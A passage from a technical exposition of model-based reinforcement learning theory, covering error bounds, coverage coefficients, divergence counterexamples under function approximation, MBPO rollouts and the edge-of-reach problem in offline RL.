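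The worst case is also hard to measure, partly because there is no data on untried actions. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) studies learners that sort state-action pairs into groups and notes that one can estimate a worst-case residual reliably only if every group has enough data.

Average error cannot simply replace δ in this analysis, because averaging over next states can raise the data-weighted average error, even though it never raises the worst-case error. Suppose a value table is wrong by 1 at a state that makes up 1% of the data and is right everywhere else, so its average error is 0.01. If every other state leads to that one under the current policy, a single sweep at γ = 0.9 spreads an error of 0.9 to 99% of the data. The average error grows about ninetyfold, although the sweep is a contraction in the worst-case norm. Munos and Szepesvári (2008),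 in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, identify this amplification, repeated over many steps, as the main way errors can grow.

### Coverage coefficients

A bound based on average error therefore has to account for where a policy goes. Let d^π(s,a) be the share of its discounted time that π spends taking action a in state s in the real world, where a visit t steps away has weight (1−γ)γᵗ. Let δ(s,a) be the misplaced probability at that one state and action. Splitting the one-step gap so that the real transitions carry the later errors, and then following those transitions forward, gives

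|V̂^π − V^π| ≤ γ/(1−γ)² × Σ over s and a of d^π(s,a) δ(s,a)

at the starting state. This has the form of the old simulation lemma, but an average over the policy's own visits replaces the worst case. In stay-or-jump, an agent that jumps spends a tenth of its discounted time on the jump, so the average is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the bound is 7.2, exactly the true error.

The agent can't compute that average from its log, which has its own distribution of states and actions, d^data. The coverage coefficient, or concentrability coefficient, is the largest ratio between the two:

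C = max over s and a of d^π(s,a) / d^data(s,a)

If C = 20, the policy spends at most 20 times as large a share of its time on any state and action as the log does. Its average model error is then at most 20 times the average over the data, and in general

|V̂^π − V^π| ≤ γ C × (average of δ(s,a) over the data) / (1−γ)²

Suppose jumps made up one in a thousand transitions in the stay-or-jump log, the log had good coverage of G and the pit, and the model still kept its wrong guess. The average error would be only 0.0008, which would look excellent in a validation report. But C would be 0.1/0.001 = 100, and the bound would again be 7.2. Halving the share of jumps would halve the average error and double C.

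This line of analysis began with value and policy iteration under arbitrary errors. Munos and Szepesvári credit Munos (2003) with the assumption that no transition puts more than C times as much probability on any state as the data distribution does. C can be smaller when the dynamics are noisier. In a continuous state space, though, the assumption excludes deterministic dynamics, which put all their probability on a single point. Munos and Szepesvári therefore also use a weaker condition. They take the largest ratio that any sequence of policies could produce after m steps, and average these ratios over m with discounted weights.

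Farahmand and colleagues compare worst-case and average results of this kind. If every sweep of value iteration has an error of at most ε at any state, the loss of the resulting policy is eventually at most 2γε/(1−γ)². For policy iteration, they quote an earlier average-error version, which, with errors measured by their root mean square (RMS), reads

RMS loss ≤ 2γ/(1−γ)² × { √C × (largest RMS Bellman residual in any iteration) + a term that vanishes with more iterations }

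*On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) describes C as the penalty for replacing the worst-case norm with a weighted one. The more the dynamics tend to concentrate the agent in a few parts of the state space, the larger C is.

Farahmand and colleagues replace the largest ratio with its root mean square (RMS) over the data. This lowers the bound because a high ratio at a very rare state adds less to it. In a chain of N states where the policy drifts to one end and the data are uniform, the largest ratio approaches N and the RMS ratio only √N, or 1,000 and about 32 for 1,000 states. Farahmand and colleagues also show that the effect of an error fades exponentially with the number of iterations that follow it, so extra data help most in the last iterations. This helps an agent whose model improves as it plans, but not one with a frozen model, whose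 transition error is the same in every iteration.

### Which policies the data must cover

The coefficient depends on π, and the loss bound involves both π∗ and π̂. Chen and colleagues define a single-policy coefficient that compares the data only with the visits of π∗. It equals 1 when the logged data matches those visits exactly. Earlier work usually required a bound for every policy, which in effect means having adequate data on every state and action. Chen and colleagues say such uniform coverage is often unrealistic and may not be needed to find one good policy.

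Single-policy coverage, the weaker condition, doesn't prevent the loss in stay-or-jump. If the log consists entirely of staying in S, it matches the optimal policy perfectly and the single-policy coefficient is 1, its best possible value. The agent still jumps and loses 4.1. A planner can have good data on the right action and still choose another action about which its model is wrong. Single-policy coverage is enough only for planners that penalize poorly sampled actions. Fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits action values to recorded data, has no such penalty, and Jamieson notes in lecture slides that its proof uses the states and actions visited by both the optimal policy and the learned one.

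Munos and Szepesvári measure coverage over states alone because they assume a simulator that can try every action in each sampled state. For an offline log, coverage must be measured over state-action pairs, because a log could include many visits to S, G and the pit and still contain no jump.

It can also matter whether state visits are determined by the real dynamics or the model's. In *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, errors spread through the transitions of an approximate model, so the usual coefficients, which are based on the states that policies visit in the real environment, don't fit the analysis. A model may lead a planner to states that the policy would never reach in the real environment, such as the garbled explosion in Talvitie's video-game model.

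### When a plan leaves the data's support

The support of the data is the set of states and actions that have some chance of appearing in the log. If a policy takes an action outside it, the ratio divides a positive number by zero, and Farahmand and colleagues set the coefficient to infinity. For a policy that jumps in stay-or-jump, the bound becomes an infinite coefficient times an average error of zero, which gives no limit. More data from the same source don't help, because further records of staying change neither the coefficient nor the average error.

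Ni and colleagues describe a set of plausible models that agree with the data on their support. In stay-or-jump, that set contains every p from 0 to 1, so the value of jumping ranges from 0 to 9, and narrowing that range requires an assumption.

An infinite coefficient can at least be a warning if one can detect it. *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models* (2016) derives a coefficient that depends only on the policy the planner has computed, which makes it easier to estimate than one that ranges over all policies. When this coefficient is infinite, the error term it multiplies is vacuous. Other terms in the bound don't involve the coefficient but still contain the model's errors about the values of the optimal and computed policies.

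### Smooth models and Wasserstein distance

Assuming that the world is smooth, so that similar situations have similar outcomes, can carry information beyond the data. Total variation distance can't express this assumption because it ignores how close outcomes are to each other. If a model predicts that a robot's hand will stop at 1.00 metres and it stops at 1.01, the predicted and real outcomes have no point in common, so the distance is 1, the same as for an error of a kilometre. For a deterministic model of continuous motion, δ is therefore 1 unless the predictions are exactly right. At γ = 0.99, even the tight bound is then 99 out of 100.

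*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses Wasserstein distance instead. This is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so the error in the robot example is 0.01 metres. In a test on 100,000 randomly generated ten-state problems, each paired with a random model, Wasserstein error tracked value error well when neighbouring states had similar rewards, but it had no advantage when the rewards were random.

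Asadi and colleagues call a model Lipschitz with constant K if, for each action, one step can increase the distance between two states by a factor of at most K. Let Δ be the largest one-step Wasserstein error at any state and action. At each step of a rollout, the existing error grows by a factor of at most K and the model adds up to Δ more. After n steps the error is therefore at most

Δ (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹)

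With Δ = 1 millimetre and n = 50, the bound is just under 1 centimetre for K = 0.9, 5 centimetres for K = 1 and about 1.2 metres for K = 1.1. K can be the smaller of the model's constant and the real system's, so a designer can improve the bound by constraining the model alone.

For a problem without action choices, in which the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, the value error is then at most

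γLΔ / { (1−γ)(1−γK) }

The sum behind this formula converges only if γK is below 1. At γ = 0.99, the formula gives no bound for a system that pushes neighbouring states apart by slightly more than 1% per step. Asadi and colleagues show that the formula is tight for linear deterministic dynamics and a linear reward.

They also tested the effect of limiting K. On Cart Pole, a standard pole-balancing task, they trained networks with different caps on their weights from 15,000 transitions. They then trained policies inside the resulting models, using the real reward function, and ran those policies in the real task. An intermediate cap gave the best policies on both Cart Pole and the Pendulum task. This fits the theory, since a loose cap lets errors compound and a very tight one presumably prevents the network from representing the true motion.

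The assumption that Δ bounds the error everywhere is as strong as its total variation counterpart. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes it as a supremum over all states and actions. A small K slows the growth of errors but doesn't make the one-step predictions accurate. For example, a model in which no action changes the state has K = 1 and may be wrong everywhere.

Smoothness helps with unvisited states if one assumes that the real system is smooth too, with constant K_real. Suppose the model's error at a recorded state is e. By the triangle inequality, its error for the same action at a state distance x away is at most e + (K_model + K_real)x, so the guarantee weakens gradually with distance from the data instead of vanishing where the data ends. But K_real depends on how the real system behaves in states the agent hasn't visited, so the log can't confirm it. The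 bound also applies only within a single action. Data on staying doesn't constrain the effects of jumping, so p is still unknown. With continuous actions, such as motor torques, one could also assume that similar actions have similar effects.

### A contraction on state distributions

Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the contraction argument to the distribution of states the agent visits, which is closer to what training measures. Their Bellman flow operator takes a distribution over states, moves it one step forward under a policy, and mixes the result with the starting distribution in proportions γ and 1 − γ. The operator is a contraction with factor γ in total variation distance, and its fixed point is the policy's discounted distribution of visits.

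Therefore, as in the progress check for value iteration, the distance from any distribution to the fixed point is at most 1/(1−γ) times the distance that one application of the operator moves it. Fan and Ramadge apply the model's flow operator to the real visit distribution of the policy that collected the data. This moves the distribution by at most γ times the model's average error on those visits, so for rewards in [0,1], the model's error in evaluating that policy is at most γ/(1−γ)² times that average. The bound requires neither a worst-case error nor a coverage coefficient.

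The difficulty returns when the planner changes the policy. Fan and Ramadge add terms for the average total variation distance between the old and new policies' action choices, averaged first over the old policy's visits in the real environment and then over the new policy's visits in the model. In stay-or-jump, these averages are 1 and 0.1. The transition term is zero, but the policy terms bring the bound to 110, even though no value exceeds 10. If the two averages were equal and the model were perfect on the data, keeping the bound below a tenth of the largest possible value would require the policies to differ on at most about one action in 200 at γ = 0.9, and one in 2,000 at γ = 0.99. Fan and Ramadge therefore assume that the algorithm keeps the new policy close to the old one.

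For deterministic dynamics, the analysis uses Wasserstein distance instead, under which the flow operator isn't always a contraction. It is a contraction if γη is below 1, where η combines the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, in both state and action, with that of the policy. The policy matters because one that reacts sharply to small differences in state can drive neighbouring states apart even when the dynamics have small Lipschitz constants. If the reward is also smooth, the average prediction error on the data bounds the value error for the policy that collected the data.

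Fan and Ramadge show that a simple system with position, velocity and acceleration meets the condition if the time step is short enough. But at a fixed γ, a shorter step also shortens the agent's horizon in seconds, and raising γ to restore that horizon cancels the benefit of the shorter step.

Unlike several earlier analyses, they do not assume that the value function is smooth, because that assumption often fails near the edge of stability. For example, a slight push to a robot's leg can decide whether the robot falls, and so greatly change its future rewards.

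If γη isn't below 1, Fan and Ramadge can still prove a bound under a weaker smoothness condition, but it only limits how far a policy's real value can exceed its value in the model. A policy that works well in reality will therefore also look good in the model, but so may one that fails in reality.

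## When function approximation breaks the contraction

The bounds so far limit how far V̂, the model's fixed point, can be from V∗, and they assume that the planner reaches V̂. A planner that stores one number per state does reach it, but few practical planners can store a table that large.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) used Tetris as an example in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*. The wall of bricks occupies a grid of 20 by 10 squares, each full or empty, which allows up to 2²⁰⁰ configurations, or about 10⁶⁰. No computer could store a value for each, so Tsitsiklis and Van Roy described a position by two features, the height of the wall and the number of holes in it. The table of values then needs only 4,221 entries. Other planners compute values with a weighted sum of features or a neural network. A limited number of adjustable weights determines every state's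 value, so correcting one value usually changes others.

The optimal values are unknown until the problem is solved, so the planner can't fit these weights to them. It computes targets by applying the Bellman update to its current values at a sample of states, then chooses the weights that best fit those targets. If M denotes this fitting step, one sweep replaces V with MT̂V instead of T̂V.

T̂ shrinks worst-case distances by a factor of γ. If the fit can stretch them by a factor of κ, the guaranteed factor for the whole sweep is γκ, and Banach's theorem applies only if γκ is below 1.

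### A two-state counterexample

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy show that a standard least-squares fit can stretch distances enough to make value iteration diverge. Their example has two states, no choices and no rewards. The first state leads to the second, and the second leads back to itself. The planner has an exact model of this. It gives the first state a feature of 1 and the second a feature of 2, and stores a single weight w, so its values for the two states are w and 2w. The true values are both zero, which the planner can represent by setting w to 0.

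Because both states lead to the second, both have the target 2γw. The fit chooses the new weight w′ that minimises

(w′ − 2γw)² + (2w′ − 2γw)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w′ = 6γw, so

w′ = (6/5) γ w

When γ is above 5/6, w grows without limit unless it starts at zero. The table shows the second state's value after 50 sweeps, starting from w = 1.

| γ | Growth of w per sweep | Second state's value, fitted | Second state's value, without a fit |
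|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.00003 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 94 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 1.188 | about 11,000 | 1.21 |

The factor of 6/5 comes from the fit alone. For targets y₁ and y₂, least squares sets the second state's value to 0.4y₁ + 0.8y₂. If both targets rise by 1, that value rises by 1.2.

Least squares never increases ordinary straight-line distance. For example, it moves the targets (1, 1) to (0.6, 1.2), which are 1.34 from zero instead of 1.41. But the Bellman update can increase this distance. At γ = 0.9, it turns the values (0, 1) into (0.9, 0.9), which are 1.27 from zero instead of 1. So under either way of measuring distance, one half of the sweep can increase it.

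*TD Convergence* (2023) explains the divergence of a close variant by considering each state's updates separately. An update at the first state moves its value towards its target, but because the two states share a weight, the target moves in the same direction 2γ times as far. At γ = 0.9, raising the first state's value by 1 raises its target by 1.8. Updates at the second state pull the weight back towards zero, but when the planner counts both states equally, they are too weak to prevent divergence at high discount factors.

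In the example, the reward is correct and the true operator T is a contraction, so both premises of the original argument hold for T. The computed update is not a contraction, so the third step doesn't follow.

### What Baird's counterexample adds

Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows that the weights can diverge even when they can represent every value function exactly. The single weight in the previous example can't, because it forces the second state's value to be twice the first's. The version of Baird's counterexample in Sutton and Barto's textbook has seven states and eight weights, which can represent any table of seven values. All rewards are zero. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh state, but the updates count all seven states equally.

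The planner takes small gradient steps instead of computing a complete fit. Each of the first six states has the value 2wᵢ + w₈, where wᵢ is its own weight, and the seventh has the value w₇ + 2w₈. When the value of one of the six is below its target, the step raises w₈. This raises the seventh state's value by twice as much, which raises the target too. Updates at six states can raise w₈ in this way, and only updates at the seventh counteract them. The weights diverge even with expected updates, which remove all randomness.

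A complete fit would prevent divergence in Baird's example, because it would reproduce T's output exactly and leave the contraction intact. The two-state example diverges even with complete fits. Neural networks can have both problems, because they train by gradient steps and share weights between states.

### Evaluating a fixed policy on its own states

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove that a linear value function converges for a fixed policy if the learner samples states as often as the policy visits them in the long run. The distance between two value functions here is their root mean square difference, with each state s weighted by d(s), its long-run share of visits. Averaging over next states can't increase this distance, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and a step of the policy leaves d unchanged.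 Discounting then multiplies the distance by γ. A least-squares fit with the same weights doesn't increase it, so the whole sweep is a contraction.

In the two-state example, an agent spends almost all its time in the second state. At γ = 0.9, the weight shrinks if the second state receives more than two-thirds of the updates, so weighting the updates by how often the policy visits each state restores convergence. The same weighting restores convergence in Baird's example.

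A Dyna-style planner usually breaks this condition because it starts imagined transitions from states that older policies visited. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is loose. Lecture slides from Tulane University state that the error after convergence is at most 1/(1−γ) times that of the best linear fit, or ten times at γ = 0.9. This error is averaged over the policy's own visits, so the bound allows large errors at states the policy rarely reaches.

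A nonlinear value function can also cause divergence. *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (2019) describes a three-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy with zero reward and a value function that depends nonlinearly on one parameter. As the parameter changes, the three values trace a spiral. The Bellman update points towards zero, but the values can only move along the curve, and the closest available direction leads outwards, so they diverge from any starting point.

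Planning also changes the policy, so the distribution d is no longer fixed. Fairbank and a co-author construct a simple problem on which several standard algorithms, including some with convergence proofs for fixed policies, diverge when the agent always acts greedily on its current values. In a different set-up, Gordon proves in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights of two popular algorithms may oscillate forever but must stay within a bounded region. One of these algorithms trained TD-Gammon, the well-known backgammon program.

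### Averaging and kernel methods

For planning with a maximum over actions, restricting the fitting method gives the most general guarantee. *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (Gordon, 1995) treats fitting methods as maps that expand or contract distances, and proves convergence for a class that includes k-nearest-neighbour averaging. That method sets a state's value to the average target of the k closest sample states, using weights that are nonnegative, sum to 1 and don't depend on the targets. An average can't change by more than the largest change in any target, so κ is at most 1 and the sweep contracts by γ. By contrast, the least-squares weights for the second state in the two-state example sum to 1.2.

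Gordon also observes that an approximate algorithm for one environment is an exact algorithm for a different one. Suppose an averager gives sample state j the weight k(s′,j) when it computes the value of s′. The planner then behaves as if action a in sample state i led to sample state j with probability

P̃(j|i,a) = Σ over s′ of P̂(s′|i,a) k(s′,j)

These are proper probabilities, so the planner is solving a third environment, P̃, which differs from both the learned model and reality. The planner's fixed point is unique, but it is the optimal value for P̃.

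For the simplest averager, which gives every state in a group the same value, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy bound the additional error. If optimal values within a group differ by at most e, the fixed point is within e/(1−γ) of the optimal values, and the resulting policy loses at most 2γe/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the bounds are 0.1 and 1.8. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy give an example that attains both, though they expect such cases to be rare in applications. When the planner uses a learned model, these bounds are relative to V̂, and the model's own error must be added.

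In *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ormoneit and Sen (2002) apply local averaging directly to recorded transitions, with weights that fall as states get farther apart. According to the abstract, the method converges to the unique solution of an approximate Bellman equation from any starting values. As data accumulate, the resulting policy approaches the optimal one, a property they say neural networks and other parametric methods lack. They also find that every way of estimating values is biased, typically more than in a comparable regression problem. *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning in Average-Cost Problems* extends the approach to grids and trees.

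None of this supplies information about untried actions. Suppose we run a nearest-neighbour planner on the stay-or-jump problem with a log that contains only stays. The closest record to a jump is a stay, so the planner predicts that jumping leaves the agent in S. Jumping then appears to be worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the agent stays. Staying is the right choice if the true p is 0.1, but the agent loses 3.1 by staying if p is 0.9. The planner converges to the same unique fixed point in both cases.

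Even an averager can fail to converge when the agent's choices determine how often it updates each state. In *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning*, Gordon gives an example in which the agent chooses between two paths. The last step costs 1 on the upper path and 2 on the lower, but the learner must store a single value for both. When one path looks better by chance, the agent follows it more often, which lowers the shared cost estimate if it is the upper path and raises it if it is the lower. The agent can't learn from the shared value which path costs less, so its preference keeps switching and the estimate oscillates forever. More generally, Gordon bounds the size of such oscillations by how well the approximator can represent the optimal values and how often the agent tries its least-used action.

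### Models that don't predict probabilities

So far the fit has caused the trouble, and each row of the model has still been a probability distribution. A model can also predict features directly, and then nothing forces its predictions to behave like averages of real states. Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2012), in *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping*, study the linear case. A matrix F turns the current feature vector φ into a predicted next one, Fφ, and a vector b predicts the reward as b·φ. If the planner's values are also linear, with weights θ, their fixed point is

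θ = (I − γFᵀ)⁻¹ b

where I is the identity matrix and Fᵀ the transpose of F. The planner generates feature vectors, predicts what follows each one, and makes ordinary temporal-difference updates. Sutton and colleagues prove that this converges to θ if the numerical radius of F, the largest value of x·Fx over vectors x of length 1, is at most 1. Unlike in Baird's example, the distribution of starting vectors then affects neither convergence nor the limit, as long as the vectors span every direction.

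Fitting such a model to the two-state example shows how the two kinds of failure are connected. Both states lead to a state with feature 2, so the best single number F minimises (2 − F)² + (2 − 2F)², which gives F = 6/5. The linear model therefore predicts that the feature grows by 20% at every step, although the true feature never exceeds 2. If each sweep applies the model's update in full, planning in this model multiplies the weight by (6/5)γ per sweep, the same factor as before.

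A model of this kind may have no meaningful values. Suppose one feature grows by 20% per step and the predicted reward equals the feature. If the feature starts at 1 and γ = 0.9, the discounted rewards are 1, 1.08, 1.17 and so on, and their sum is infinite. Sutton and colleagues call such planning problems ill posed and note that no real finite Markov decision process could behave this way.

Residual-gradient updates follow the full gradient of the squared Bellman error, including the effect of the weights on the target. These updates converge for any F for which the fixed-point formula has a solution. In the growing-feature example, the formula gives 1/(1 − 1.08) = −12.5, so the planner would converge to a negative value for a stream of positive rewards, with a Bellman residual of zero.

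The numerical radius of F can exceed 1 even when the model's predictions shrink to zero. For example, if F maps the features (x₁, x₂) to (3x₂, 0), every vector becomes zero after two steps, but the numerical radius is 1.5. At γ = 0.9, the temporal-difference updates then diverge if the two features are strongly correlated in the starting vectors.

When there are several actions, each has its own matrix. Sutton and colleagues extend the proof to any fixed policy whose combined model meets the condition. They say the theory is less clear for control, because the combination of matrices changes with the policy.

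Experiments by Sutton and colleagues also show that faster planning can make early results worse. One planner chose which features to update so that changes in value would spread efficiently. On a chain of 98 states, it at first learned more slowly than the alternatives. They attribute this to its better planning, which made it follow the model more closely when the model was still highly variable after a few episodes. When they supplied a well-trained model, this planner was best from the start.

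Neural latent models, which predict the next vector produced by an encoder, have no probability constraint either. For a network f that maps a latent vector z and an action a to a next vector, the model operator is

(T̂V)(z) = max over a of { r(z,a) + γ V(f(z,a)) }

The Bellman update for this model is a contraction as long as rewards are bounded, as it is for any model that predicts a single next state. If the transition function f lengthens vectors by 20% per step and the reward predictor is linear, values can be infinite, as above. Capping the predicted reward at 1 restores the contraction. But after 15 steps the vector is still about 15 times its original length, and the reward predictor may never have trained on anything like it. MuZero rescales each predicted vector to a range from 0 to 1, which stops this growth but doesn't make the prediction accurate.

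### The forward-backward operator

Forward-backward representation learning trains two networks so that an agent can plan for a reward chosen after training. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a task vector z, and the backward network B takes a later state and action. The dot product of their outputs estimates how much discounted time the policy for z will spend at that later state and action, relative to how common the pair is in the data. Given a reward function, the agent computes z as the reward-weighted average of B's outputs over the data. It then takes the action whose forward vector has the highest dot product with z.

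Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that the Bellman operator behind this method is not a γ-contraction. This is because the forward network determines the policy, which in turn determines the visits the network has to predict.

In ordinary value iteration, the policy also depends on the values, but a small change in the values changes the maximum only slightly, even when it changes the policy. Suppose two actions score 5.00 and 4.99, and each leads permanently to a different room. If the second score rises by 0.02, the agent switches rooms, but the maximum rises by only 0.01. The forward-backward operator predicts where the agent goes, so the same change can reduce the predicted share of time in the first room from 100% to zero. The operator can therefore map two nearly identical inputs to very different outputs,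 so it is not a contraction.

Zheng and colleagues note that the operator has several fixed points and leave its convergence as an open problem; the proof doesn't show that the method diverges. They tested the method on a problem with three states and three actions, small enough to compute the right answers exactly. After 100,000 gradient steps, the error in the predicted visit ratios was still about 0.04. A simplified version, which predicts visits only for the policy that collected the data, reduced its errors to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps.

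That version then improves on the data-collecting policy only once, so it may miss behaviour that takes several rounds of improvement to find. In practice this limitation did little harm. The version scored higher than the original in eight of ten groups of simulated control tasks, although several margins were small.

Zheng and colleagues also show that a representation can be too small to give accurate values even when the reward is correct. If its dimension is below the number of state-action pairs, its error in the optimal action values is arbitrarily large for some rewards.

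### Target networks and how often values diverge

Most deep reinforcement learning software computes targets from a separate copy of the value network, called a target network. It either refreshes the copy at intervals or moves it slowly towards the current weights, as Zheng and colleagues do in their simplified method. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) presents target networks as a way to stabilise training, along with experience replay, which trains on randomly chosen past transitions. Bista also lists assuming that convergence with tables carries over to neural networks as a practical pitfall.

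If a target network stays frozen long enough, gradient steps finish fitting its targets before they change. This restores the contraction in Baird's counterexample. In the two-state counterexample, it produces exactly the update w′ = (6/5)γw once per refresh, so the values still diverge, but more slowly.

A programmer could also cap the targets at the largest possible value, which is 10 at γ = 0.9. In the two-state example, a positive weight then grows until both targets reach the cap, and the fit settles at w = 6. The planner assigns values of 6 and 12 to two states whose true value is 0, and further sweeps don't change them.

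Residual-gradient updates avoid the moving target, but Gordon, citing Baird, notes that in a random environment they need two independent samples of the next state from the same starting state. A real agent rarely gets the second sample, but a learned model can generate as many as needed. The updates then reduce the residual under the model, so the limits already described still apply.

It is hard to predict from theory how often such failures occur with large networks. Chen and colleagues concentrate on finite tables without function approximation and write that sharp, complete results exist only in relatively basic settings. In the best-known systematic test, from 2018, Hado van Hasselt and colleagues trained many variants of deep Q-learning on Atari games. They rarely saw values grow without limit, but in many runs the estimates exceeded the largest value the rewards allowed. Separate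 target networks made this less common. Those agents learned from real transitions. Rollouts that are too short can also make values explode in agents that learn from imagined transitions.

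## Short rollouts and failures with exact dynamics

Designers of planning agents usually keep rollouts short because a model's errors accumulate and unstable dynamics magnify them. The error added at each step also tends to grow as predicted states drift away from the recorded ones and the model has to extrapolate.

Janner, Fu and colleagues illustrate this in *When to Trust Your Model* with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They ran the actions from a 450-step hopping sequence through their learned model 1,000 times. The predictions spread further apart as the rollout went on, and the regular pattern of the hops became hard to recognise.

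### Branched rollouts in MBPO

The same work introduced MBPO in 2019. Many model-based methods of the time started every imagined rollout at the beginning of the task, so they had to imagine 999 steps to learn anything about the thousandth. Researchers therefore often tested them on shortened versions of the standard tasks. MBPO instead branches its rollouts from states that the agent has really visited, at any point in an episode. It works as follows:

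1. Train a group of neural networks on the real transitions collected so far. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Act in the real environment and record the result.
3. Pick recorded states at random and run the current policy from each of them for k steps in the model, choosing one of the networks at random for each step.
4. Update the policy and value function on the imagined transitions, 20 to 40 times per real step.

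Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times before the networks train again. With k = 1, the rollouts have the form Sutton proposed for Dyna.

A bound on the policy's real return was meant to guide the choice of k. Let ε_π be the largest total variation distance, at any state, between the action choices of the current policy and those of the policy that collected the data. Let ε_m be the model's average error on the data-collecting policy's states, taken at the time step where it is largest. For rewards between 0 and 1, the real return is at least the return under branched rollouts minus

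2 { γᵏ ε_π/(1−γ)² + 2ε_π/(1−γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ) }

The first term falls as k grows, because the rollouts depend less on the old policy's behaviour. The last term rises because the model's errors accumulate. One more step lowers the first term by γᵏε_π/(1−γ) and raises the last by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ), which is always larger. As Janner and colleagues point out, the bound taken literally makes k = 0 the best choice, which means not using the model at all.

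The culprit is the sum ε_m + 2ε_π, which assumes the worst about how the model copes with a new policy. When they measured this, the model's error did rise as the policy moved away from the data, but more slowly when the model had trained on more data. With a measured error ε′ for the current policy in place of the worst case, the amount to subtract becomes

2 { γᵏ ε_π/(1−γ)² + kε′/(1−γ) }

Now one more step tightens the bound as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε′. For γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε′ = 0.05, the best k is 69, but even there the bound subtracts about 1,690 from a return that can't exceed 100. The bound supports using the model for a limited number of steps, but with values like these it guarantees nothing about the resulting policy.

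The experiments gave stronger evidence for short rollouts. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance of soft actor-critic (SAC), a leading model-free method, after 3 million. On Hopper, the best schedule raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 during training, although single-step rollouts provided much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse even though the model was still accurate enough for that length, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. Returns in the Hopper model closely tracked real returns, so the policy didn't seem to be exploiting the model's errors.

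Short rollouts became common practice, including for offline agents, which can't correct an overvalued state by visiting it.

### States at the edge of reach

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the exact dynamics, and performance fell on most of the datasets they tried, often to almost nothing. This result conflicts with the usual theory, in which offline planning of this kind is ordinary reinforcement learning inside an approximate environment, so a better model should give a better policy and a perfect model should give the best one.

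Their explanation concerns the last step of each rollout, where the planner takes the value of the final state from its current value function (bootstrapping). This works if other rollouts pass through the same state earlier, since the planner then also updates that state's value. A state is *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it from the recorded states at step k of a rollout but none can reach it sooner. Such a state appears in the imagined transitions only as a next state, so the planner uses its value as a target for other updates but never updates it.

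The stay-or-jump example shows the effect with exact dynamics. Suppose the model has the true p of 0.1, the log consists entirely of stays in S, and k = 1. G and the pit are then both edge-of-reach. If the planner's table starts with a value of 8 for each, jumping seems to be worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the agent jumps. The reward and every transition probability are correct, and the update for S is a contraction with factor 0.9, but its fixed point depends on the initial values of G and the pit, which the planner never updates. With k = 2, the rollouts continue for a step from G and the pit, the planner learns that these are worth 10 and 0, and the agent stays.

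When values are stored in a table, the initial error has a limited effect. Sims and colleagues show that an error of ε at the final state contributes γ^(k−t)ε to the value at step t. With a neural network the error can become much larger, because updates at ordinary states can also raise the values of edge-of-reach states, which raises the targets, as in the two-state counterexample. The policy makes this worse by choosing the actions with the highest estimated values, which lead towards the most overvalued states.

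The main experiments used D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets from simulated robots, on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, the "mixed" data from its training history, and the "medium-expert" data from a partly trained policy and an expert. MOBILE, the strongest existing method, subtracts a penalty wherever its model is uncertain. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as the remedy.

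| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
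| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Giving MOBILE the exact dynamics removed the model's errors, but it also removed the penalty, because an exact model has no uncertainty. The penalty had been suppressing a second problem, which an accurate model does not solve, so the collapse doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful in itself. Other methods that penalise model uncertainty would fail in the same way, since without the penalty they all reduce to the same procedure.

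Errors in the learned model's rewards do not seem to explain the overestimation in ordinary use. Sims and colleagues ran the procedure with a learned model and no penalty, and the estimated values grew past 10¹⁰. At γ = 0.99, rewards would have to be around 10⁸ per step to produce such values. The model's rewards averaged between 2 and 5 on the three datasets examined, no higher than the real ones.

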